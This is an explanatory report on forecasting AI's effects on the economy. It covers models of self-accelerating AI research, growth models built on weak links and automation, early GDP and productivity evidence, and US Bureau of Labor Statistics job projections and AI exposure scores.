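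Tadepalli objects that most models of AI research, including the one Chan and colleagues use to calculate their speed-up, assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover a growing number of tasks. An explosion requires the returns for both capability and efficiency to exceed one, and in the long run the smaller return determines the pace.

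The capability return is the 3.45 described above. The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff, both on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth. The first, which gets half the weight, is the fall in the cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, that cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other estimates are a factor of 2.7 for training language models, 2.5 for image recognition, and about 1.1 for the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. The average is about 2.5 a year, and staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

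Since every input is uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of input values from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of them. In another 37% only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

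| | Chan and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of automation | Complete | Partial, as in 2026 | Still advancing, never complete |
| Quantity estimated | r | Rise in research effort per index point | Capability and efficiency returns |
| Central estimate | about 1.4 | 9% | 3.45 and 1.07 |
| Needed for acceleration | more than 1 | more than 15% | both more than 1 |
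| Shortage of computing power for experiments | Left out | Allowed for in theory, little data | Left out |

These results can all be true, because the loop could be too weak today and become strong enough once AI can do nearly everything. They conflict only over the returns to research, mostly because Cunningham and colleagues include computing power in research effort, while Tadepalli counts only staff. Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07, close enough to the threshold of one that small choices can move it to the other side. With computing power included, Tadepalli's research inputs grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and the return falls to 0.80. If Tadepalli instead left out the estimate of scale-independent gains, the return would rise to about 1.26.

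The intervals are wide for the same reason. The 95% interval for the efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

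### What the newer figures change

The faster growth of METR's time horizon changes these calibrations very little. Replacing Tadepalli's doubling time of 131 days with the roughly 3.5 months that METR gives for recent models would raise the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.2. But efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. A forecaster who tracks only the time horizon would be tracking a condition that AI progress already seems to meet.

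The laboratories' figures are more direct evidence of how much AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, this effect is roughly the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of better AI relative to more AI. An older study puts that relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget this way would fall just short.

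No laboratory publishes the share of its research computing that goes to running AI agents. OpenAI has said that the share it devotes to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could now be anything from a tiny fraction to most of the total. If running agents has become a large part of research spending, then research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithms have been improving faster too, that would lower the return to research and partly offset the gain.

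The doubling of agents' success rates between March and October is good evidence that AI's contribution is rising, but it doesn't convert into a percentage per index point. The easiest research tasks go to agents first, and as OpenAI points out, the tasks hardest to automate then take up more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck. The company also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it had more computers to run them on.

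### Narrow and temporary acceleration

Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, it may not speed up progress in everything AI can do. The loop needs AI to get better at finding better algorithms, a narrow capability that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Both depend on algorithmic efficiency, but broad capabilities may also need data that better algorithms can't supply. AI might then improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but more slowly in biology, where an experiment can take weeks. Extrapolating from AI's progress in programming would then produce too high a forecast of its effect on hospitals.

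Acceleration could also stop after a while because AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 computing hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it a thousand times as fast cuts the total to just over 50. The early gains look like the start of an explosion, but the total can't fall below 50 hours unless the other step also gets faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

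Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs, which need compute-intensive training to test. Agents succeeded at only 25% of OpenAI's tasks in writing the code that runs its models, which is a reason for caution because Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to do well in that area. Still, agents could fail at three quarters of such tasks and save a lot of compute with the rest.

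### Data that laboratories could publish

The most useful missing figure is how fast algorithms have become more efficient since 2024. Outsiders used to estimate this by comparing models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them, but the leading companies have released little information about training since then. Measuring efficiency at several model sizes would be even more useful, because it would show how much of the progress depends on ever larger training runs. Tadepalli's test depends on the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance.

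Cunningham and colleagues also want laboratories to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require such reports, since companies use their best systems internally before anyone outside sees them.

To test whether experiments are the bottleneck, which spending data would not settle, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest a cheaper version where AI agents supply the extra labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. An answer that doubling the researchers alone would barely help would be evidence against a software intelligence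 explosion, however many tasks AI could do.

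## From faster research to faster economic growth

If AI research starts to accelerate on its own, the effect on GDP may still be surprisingly small for a long time, which matters to anyone forecasting living standards or tax revenue. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers do huge calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. Jones, who also devised the research equation behind most of the models above, counts such decisions among the economy's weak links.

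### How weak links limit output

Economists describe weak links with a production function, an equation for how much an economy can make from its tasks:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. As in Tadepalli's model, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, output can't grow far unless the amount of every task grows.

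In an economy with two tasks, writing software and caring for patients, and with σ at 0.5, the equation simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). One unit of each task gives an output of 0.5. Increasing software to a million units while care stays at one nearly doubles output, to just under 1, and output can't exceed 1 without more care. If σ were 2, the same increase in software would raise output from 4 to about a million.

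The equation also gives the most an economy can gain from AI. Suppose AI provides an unlimited supply of tasks that account for a share s of spending, while the rest of the economy stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of spending on the tasks AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times |
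| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times |

Jones's best-known example is software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. An unlimited supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer, the figure in the right-hand column. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a second calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up 50% of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

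These gains could be much larger if the workers AI replaces move into the remaining tasks. The formula holds the output of those tasks fixed, which assumes that the replaced accountants and programmers do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), as in Tadepalli's limit for research. With half the tasks automated and σ at 0.2, output would then rise to 2.4 times its original level instead of 1.2 times. The actual gain depends on how many accountants can become nurses or electricians, and how soon.

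Productivity growth in a sector can also shrink its share of spending. *On not feeling the AGI*, a LessWrong post, quotes the economist Benjamin Jones on an Illinois farmer who in 2018 harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. The post also notes that farming has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. As corn got cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, so each further improvement in farming added less to the economy.

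Computers have followed a similar path. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to owners of computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity of substitution between tasks below one would produce this decline, because the price of a task would then fall proportionally more than its quantity rises.

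Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Nobody has measured it directly, so they rely on estimates of how easily capital as a whole can replace labour as a whole. One review of these estimates found an average of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are upper limits on σ, because firms can replace workers partly by automating new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. However, the evidence comes from past machines, and an AI system that could do a task in many different ways might be easier to substitute.

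The framework goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. They asked how growth could have stayed steady in the twentieth century despite so much automation. Part of the answer is that automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, while improving the machines lowers it, and the two effects can cancel. An economy can therefore keep growing at a steady 2% while automation spreads, so a long record of steady growth is weaker evidence against a later acceleration than it looks. Benjamin Jones and a co-author later worked out these cancelling effects in more detail. Aghion and colleagues also showed that growth could explode if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

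### Research fields that speed one another up

Most of the loops in the last section ran through AI software alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the rest of the economy. Better software helps people design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and higher output pays for more of everything. Growth in their model becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if

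f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The terms are:

- f_Y is the share of workers' tasks in producing ordinary goods and services that AI does.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of research tasks that AI does in software, in hardware (mainly chips) and in all other technology.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how much harder each further improvement becomes in those three fields.
- α is capital's share of national income, about a third.

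The condition comes from following an increase in AI labour round the loop. AI labour is the number of chips, multiplied by how much each chip can compute, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If AI labour rises by 1%, software research effort rises by f_S percent, and software eventually improves by f_S/β_S percent. Chips similarly improve by f_H/β_H percent, and general technology by f_A/β_A percent. Better general technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more buildings and machines, which raise output again. This added capital multiplies the technology's effect on output by 1/(1−α), or about 1.5. AI also does ordinary work, which adds f_Y percent to output once the economy has built the extra capital. A richer economy then buys proportionally more chips.

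Adding all of this up gives the further rise in AI labour caused by the original 1% rise. If the further rise is more than 1%, each trip round the loop produces a bigger rise than the last.

Davidson and colleagues set β_S at about 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1. The value for β_H is Bloom and colleagues' figure for computer chips, and the value for β_A is close to their figure for the American economy. The table shows how much each sector adds to the sum when α is one third.

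| Sector | If AI did all the work | If AI did all software research and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 7.48 | 1.32 |

If AI did the same share of the work in every sector, the sum would pass one once that share exceeded 1/7.48, or about 13%. If AI worked only on software and hardware research, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%. If it worked only on hardware research, the threshold would be 1/5, or 20%. Hardware research adds so much to the sum because its β is so low.

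Automating software research alone brings the sum to exactly one, the borderline, so a little automation anywhere else pushes it over. Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. The six years start when software research is fully automated, which no laboratory has achieved, so the result isn't a forecast for 2032.

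The result is fairly robust to an error in any one number, but less so to errors in several. Tadepalli's lower estimate of the returns to research on AI, 0.80, corresponds to a β_S of 1.25 and would reduce the sum from 1.32 to 1.12. A β_H of 0.5, which would be plausible if chipmakers owed much of their progress to research in other fields, would reduce it to 1.17. With both changes, the sum is 0.97 and growth doesn't explode.

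AI probably already does more than 20% of the tasks in some kinds of research, yet growth hasn't exploded, as the thresholds of 13% to 20% might suggest it would. One reason is that the condition describes where the economy is heading and leaves out delays such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. Another is that each f is the percentage by which research rises when AI labour rises by 1%, which equals the share of tasks AI does only if σ is one. With weak links (σ below one), f shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in chip design, everything else stays the same, and AI labour grows tenfold. Then f falls from 20% to about 2.4% if σ is 0.5, and to about 0.1% if σ is 0.3.

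To keep f from collapsing, AI has to take over new tasks as fast as the old ones become cheap. Davidson and colleagues accept this and find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The outcome therefore depends on the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti tried to measure from history.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past growth came from automation. Since the gain from automating a task comes only after the switch, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have, their model gives

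TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

The baseline covers people's own improvement and anything else that raises productivity. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline over that period at −0.1% a year, so machines must have improved about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than people. Nearly all the growth in productivity came from using fast-improving machines on part of the work.

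Most productivity growth comes from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines improved as fast as they actually did, productivity growth would have been 87% lower, at about 0.16% a year. Improving the machines that do a fixed set of tasks has a limited effect because the tasks that are not automated hold back output.

Two steps in this accounting are shaky. First, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which tasks firms had automated in each period. They call this measurement heroic. Second, they assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects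 are easy for people but often hard for machines. If firms had automated tasks with low labour costs first, the estimate of how much faster machines improve would be less reliable.

They then run the model forwards with a feedback loop in it. AI and other machines take over some research tasks, the research produces better machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. Growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years. How fast depends on which part of the past sets the pace:

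- If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where productivity grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, income becomes infinite around 2060.

Even the second case takes more than thirty years, which is slow by the AI industry's standards. Jones and Tonetti explain that the explosion comes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Both cases include the feedback loop, so a lack of feedback can't explain why their forecast is slower than Davidson and colleagues' simulation. The simulation starts with one whole research field already automated, while Jones and Tonetti let automation spread from its current level.

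### Whether past speeds will hold

The main objection to this exercise is that AI may not spread at the same speed as any earlier machine. A combine harvester does one job, and automating a different job requires inventing another machine. A general AI system could take on thousands of kinds of office work with one release. The computer industry's record is the fastest in Jones and Tonetti's data, but it comes from a time when people wrote the software and designed the chips.

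*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) illustrates the dispute with an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which gave figures such as output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Coey attributes the gap between these figures and those of AI researchers largely to economists' view that bottlenecks are a serious constraint. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its dates changed between drafts, which is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

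A rough calculation shows how much the speed of automation matters. Suppose σ is 0.3, automated tasks quickly become almost free, and workers move evenly into the tasks that remain. If AI takes over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, about 82% are left after ten years, and output can reach at most 1.3 times its starting level, which is growth of 2.9% a year. At 20% a year, about 11% are left, and output can reach at most about 24 times its starting level, or 37% a year. If the displaced workers found nothing else useful to do, the limits on growth would be about 0.9% and 10% a year. Both sides could therefore agree on σ and still produce growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

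Two publications from Epoch AI support the fast side of this argument. *Explosive Growth from AI* concludes that AI could raise output a lot without doing every task, especially if automation happens quickly, but adds that nobody knows how much computing power an AI would need to substitute for a human worker. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho describe GATE, a model meant to reconcile the two sides by combining automation, investment and AI progress. It produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected. They recommend moderate optimism, since growth may not surge as easily in the real economy as it does in a model.

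### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept much of what AI researchers say. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10%. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline.

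They recommend choosing a level of income before choosing a growth rate. Someone who expects Americans to be twice as rich in fifteen years is forecasting growth of 4.7% a year, more than double the 2% of the past. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. Because growth would speed up gradually, reaching any given level by 2041 would require even higher rates in the later years. Starting with income is a useful check on forecasts that are too high, but it may bias people toward forecasts that are too low. Most people find a hundredfold rise hard to imagine, but people in 1800 would probably have found the rise that followed hard to imagine too.

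Moll and Imas explain why theory allows very high rates. The limit that Solow found on growth from adding machines disappears if machines do the work themselves. To take round numbers, suppose an economy invests 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Once it needs no workers,

growth rate = 0.25 × output per unit of capital − 0.05

If a fully automated economy's annual output is a third of the value of its capital, roughly today's ratio, it grows 3.3% a year. At a ratio of 0.6 it would grow 10% a year, and at 1.4 it would grow 30%. Growth is therefore very sensitive to productivity, and full automation doesn't guarantee double-digit growth.

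For double-digit growth to happen soon, Moll and Imas think five assumptions have to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly in the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a large part of their income on the things AI produces.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to make it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of what the economy produces.
5. Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

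Weak links bear on the second assumption. People may want a human teacher or a house in a particular place, and neither gets cheaper as software improves. Messy jobs that machines can't fully take over are another proposed weak link. If people spend the money they save on software on such things, the economy's growth comes to depend on sectors where progress is slow, as it did after farming became cheap.

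If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, there would be a 17% chance that all five held. But they aren't independent, because the same AI that automated research would speed up automation everywhere else. Some of them may also be unnecessary. For example, in the fully automated economy above, machines twice as productive as today's would give growth of almost 12% a year with no further technical progress, although in practice only better technology could make them that productive.

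Moll and Imas also suggest that people in the AI industry might expect too much because they work in the part of the economy that is changing fastest and may extrapolate from it to the rest. Motivated reasoning and the elegance of the mathematics may also contribute. Why people hold a belief doesn't bear on whether it's true, and economists may be extrapolating too, from 150 years of growth at about 2%.

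### Why others expect far more

The forecasts that Moll and Imas respond to are much higher than their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of about 10% to 15% a year. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has mentioned 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect the economy to double within single years of the 2030s. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (Cunningham 2025) collects dozens of such predictions alongside more cautious ones. Among the cautious forecasts, a 2023 Goldman Sachs report estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year over ten years of widespread adoption, and a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model put the gain at 0.15 points.

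AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts of the extra growth from AI range from 0.1% to 30% a year, and calculates that the highest and lowest forecasts for 2035 differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars. It attributes the gap to three assumptions that economists can already test.

People who expect fast growth have two replies to the weak-links argument. Davidson and colleagues argue that a feedback loop can keep automation ahead of the bottlenecks. The other reply is that weak links are jobs, and an AI system that could do any intellectual work could also design robots to do the physical work. When farming shrank as a share of GDP, workers who left farms found tasks that machines couldn't do. If machines could do every task, no slow sector would remain to hold back the rest. Moll and Imas don't dispute this logic for the distant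 future, such as 2080 or 2100, and argue only about the next ten to fifteen years.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views about AI, since they stay far apart even when paid to find common ground. Suppose some new evidence is five times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. Someone who first gave explosive growth a 1% chance should move to about 5%, while someone who gave it 40% should move to about 77%, so they still disagree after seeing the same evidence. An economist who takes the last 150 years of American growth as the reference class starts near 1%, and the disagreement is then partly about which past cases are comparable.

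Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, the fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per head grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on that outcome, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count.

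The bet is weaker evidence of anyone's forecast than the headline suggests. At four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance is 20%, so a person can take it while thinking that explosive growth by 2033 will probably not happen. They may need a probability somewhat above 20% to find the bet attractive, because if they won they would already be richer and an extra dollar would matter less to them. Somebody who expects growth of 8% a year by 2033, far above Moll and Imas's baseline, could comfortably take Moll's side.

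### Effects in the data so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of AI in national statistics, doing most of their analysis in June. They found that investment in data centres had risen sharply and that use of AI was growing fast, though most firms still used it lightly or not at all. The effects on the labour market and productivity were small and somewhat mixed. American productivity growth picked up in recent years, but most of the increase came before generative AI had spread. The researchers expect large and lasting effects eventually.

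Productivity data from individual industries give a similar picture. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a small set of industries accounts for most of the rise in labour productivity since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have tended to see faster productivity growth, but this explains little of the overall change. The correlation could also arise because firms that were already improving adopted AI sooner. In a survey of executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), firms reported larger gains than the researchers could measure, and the gains came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs.

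AI can raise GDP before it raises productivity, because spending on data centres counts as output in the year it happens. A forecaster who saw growth rise in 2026 could mistake a building boom for the start of an AI-driven acceleration. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes indicators for distinguishing investment-led growth from a transformation of jobs and productivity, and finds limited signs of the transformation so far. The building boom could also stop, for the reasons that worried lenders this autumn, and growth would then slow even if AI kept improving.

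These findings are evidence against the view that better AI would show up in GDP almost at once, but they help much less in judging which side is right for the 2030s. Nothing unusual would be visible in 2026 in Jones and Tonetti's slower case, or in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which begins when AI does all software research. Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.07 percentage points a year is also too small to find in the data. Most of these measurements date from before the agents' sharp improvement over the summer and autumn, and firms need time to reorganise around a new tool.

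### The quantities in dispute

Jones thinks the future probably lies between explosive growth and business as usual, and that growth could exceed 5% a year once AI has automated nearly all the weak links, which he expects to take decades. He finished the essay before Anthropic approached him about a job, and has worked there, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026. His forecast and that of Davidson and colleagues come from closely related equations and differ mostly because of a few inputs.

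| Quantity | Assumption behind slower growth | Assumption behind faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at which AI takes over tasks | Similar to private business since 1950 | Similar to the computer industry, or faster |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | About 0.2 to 0.3 | Closer to 1, or low but outrun by automation |
| β for software research | Above 1 | About 1 or below |
| Spending on work that only people do | Rises as other things get cheaper | Falls as machines learn to do it |
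| Time to build factories, robots and power plants | Years, with little help from AI | Shrinks as AI speeds up design and construction |

The pace of automation probably matters most. A low σ does little to limit growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly, but limits it severely if AI doesn't. Forecasts of AI capability aren't enough to predict that pace, because firms also have to adopt the systems, and the Federal Reserve's figures suggest that most firms are at an early stage of adoption.

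Computing's share of income gives a rough early test. If AI mostly makes existing computer tasks cheaper, weak links should push the share down from 3.0%, as they have done since 2000. If AI takes over new kinds of work faster than it makes the old kinds cheaper, the share should rise and stay up. A rise during 2026 alone would be weak evidence, because the rush to build data centres has raised the price of memory chips, and owners of scarce equipment earn more even if nobody uses it to automate anything new.

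## Job forecasts built on a labour market that AI is changing

Students, careers advisers and governments use forecasts for individual occupations to decide which training to choose or fund. The best-known come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency for data on work and prices, which publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations every year. In the latest set, *Employment Projections* (2026), US employment grows from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous ten years.

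### How the Bureau makes its projections

The Bureau first projects the labour force, then the output of the whole economy, then output and employment in each industry, and finally divides each industry's jobs among occupations. At every stage it extends historical relationships into the future, and analysts then adjust the results where they expect those relationships to change.

Suppose an insurance industry has 100,000 jobs, and 4% are for claims adjusters, who work out how much to pay for damage. If the industry grows by 5% and its staffing pattern stays the same, it will employ 4,200 adjusters. An analyst who expects AI to assess photographs of the damage might lower the share to 3.5%, which gives 3,675 adjusters. The Bureau made this kind of adjustment in its previous round. In *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), it expects the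 number of claims adjusters to fall by 5.1%, from 356,100 to 337,900.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes such adjustments cautiously, when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. Its poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* describes the process. Staff used published scores of how much AI could do in each occupation to choose which to study closely, then estimated how far AI would replace workers or increase demand for them. They also wrote that their methods "are not designed for extremely rapid structural change".

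Two assumptions limit how well the projections can capture AI's effects. The first is full employment. The Bureau sets the number of jobs in the final year roughly equal to the projected labour force, minus people briefly between jobs. In the projections, anyone who loses a job to AI therefore has another by the final year, so the method can't forecast mass unemployment however good AI becomes.

The second assumption is that technology will change work about as fast as it did in the past. The Bureau argues that even when a technology advances quickly, employers take time to reorganise work around it. It also reasons that if AI raised productivity faster, and equally fast in every industry, output would be higher but the employment projections would not change. If productivity rose faster in some industries than in others, the projections would change, but the Bureau has no data on which industries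 those would be, so it keeps to the historical pattern. It warns that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

AI still raises some projections in the 2025–35 round and lowers others. The Bureau expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4.0%, or 752,100 jobs, the largest loss of any group. It expects employment at companies that run data centres and similar services to grow by 25.1%, and jobs in electricity generation to grow because AI needs power. Computer and mathematical occupations were the second fastest-growing of 22 groups in the 2024–34 round and are now fifth, with projected growth of 7.3%. AI may explain part of that revision, but the Bureau updates many other inputs every year.

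### How earlier projections turned out

In December 2015, the Bureau projected that employment would grow by 6.5% from 2014 to 2024, to 160.3 million jobs. Employment grew by 13.0%, to 170.0 million. The projection was much too low, but this error is a poor test of the assumption about technology because the method ties the total number of jobs to the number of available workers.

The mix of occupations is a better test. In a 2022 article for the Bureau, the sociologist Michael Handel studied occupations that commentators had often named as threatened by automation and found no general acceleration in job losses. This supports the gradual view, but only for the technology of that time.

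More recent figures are less reassuring. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Jobs for medical secretaries and assistants, one of the 18, grew fast, so employment in the other 17 together fell by more than 0.2%. The Bureau flagged the right occupations, but one year of data is too little to tell whether it has the pace right.

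### What exposure scores measure

Alongside its new projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a table that sorts occupations into four categories of exposure to AI (how much of the work it could do or speed up), from low to very high. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* says that a category is not a forecast of job losses, and that AI may help workers in a highly exposed occupation as well as replace them.

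Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. The most widely used method, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, scores each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and counts half if it would need extra software. If a bookkeeper's list has 20 tasks, and a model could halve the time on six of them alone and on eight more with extra software, the score is (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20, or 0.5.

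The Bureau combined five sets of scores. Three are theoretical estimates like this one, and two use records of what people ask AI systems to do, one from Anthropic and one from Microsoft. The Bureau ranked the occupations within each set, took each occupation's median rank across the theoretical sets and across the usage sets, and then used a clustering program to form the four groups.

AI can make the task lists out of date, as with the bookkeepers in the opening section. Suppose a bookkeeper works 40 hours a week and spends 20 entering invoices, 10 checking accounts and 10 advising clients. If AI can speed up only the invoice entry, half of the week is exposed. Suppose AI then cuts invoice entry to two hours, and the bookkeeper spends the 18 hours saved on checking and advising. Only 5% of the week is now exposed, but the old list still gives 50%.

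New tasks cause a different error. A bookkeeper may now spend several hours a week correcting the work of an AI agent, but that task has no score in a list made before such agents existed. The Bureau's analysts try to allow for new work separately. For example, they expect that AI-written code may be less secure and that companies will need more software testers and security specialists.

The scores also become outdated as AI improves. All three theoretical sets assume AI no better than what was available in mid-2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the ratings in one of them. The usage data are newer, but they may overrepresent early adopters. Ranking the occupations can also hide AI's progress. If AI went from being able to do 10% of the tasks in every occupation to 30%, each occupation would keep its rank and category.

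Old scores can still usefully rank occupations. The youth employment studies below mostly find larger effects in more exposed jobs, and the American study finds this using scores from 2023. These scores are much weaker evidence of how many jobs AI will affect, or when.

The official projections include only a modest effect of AI exposure. The technology site IO+ reports a 2026 study in which each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure was associated with 0.6 points less projected job growth to 2034. By that measure, an occupation with 50 points more exposure than another would be projected to grow only 3 points less over the decade.

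### When wages respond

Exposure scores leave out wages, and a forecaster who adds them usually assumes they will stay at today's level. Suppose 100 firms each pay someone $40 to do a task that AI can do for $30. At those prices every firm saves money by switching, so the forecaster predicts that all 100 will switch.

But the firms don't all switch on the same day. After the first 30 switch, the people they let go offer to do the task elsewhere for $28, and pay at the other firms falls to match. The remaining 70 firms then have no reason to switch, because a person costs less than AI. If going back would cost the first 30 firms more than $2 a task, they stay with AI. So only 30 firms switch, and the forecast of 100 was more than three times too high. The workers still lose a lot, since the 70 who keep their jobs earn 30% less.

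The forecaster relied on a $40 wage, but the switch to AI changed it. The wage is endogenous here, like the speed of research in the growth models above.

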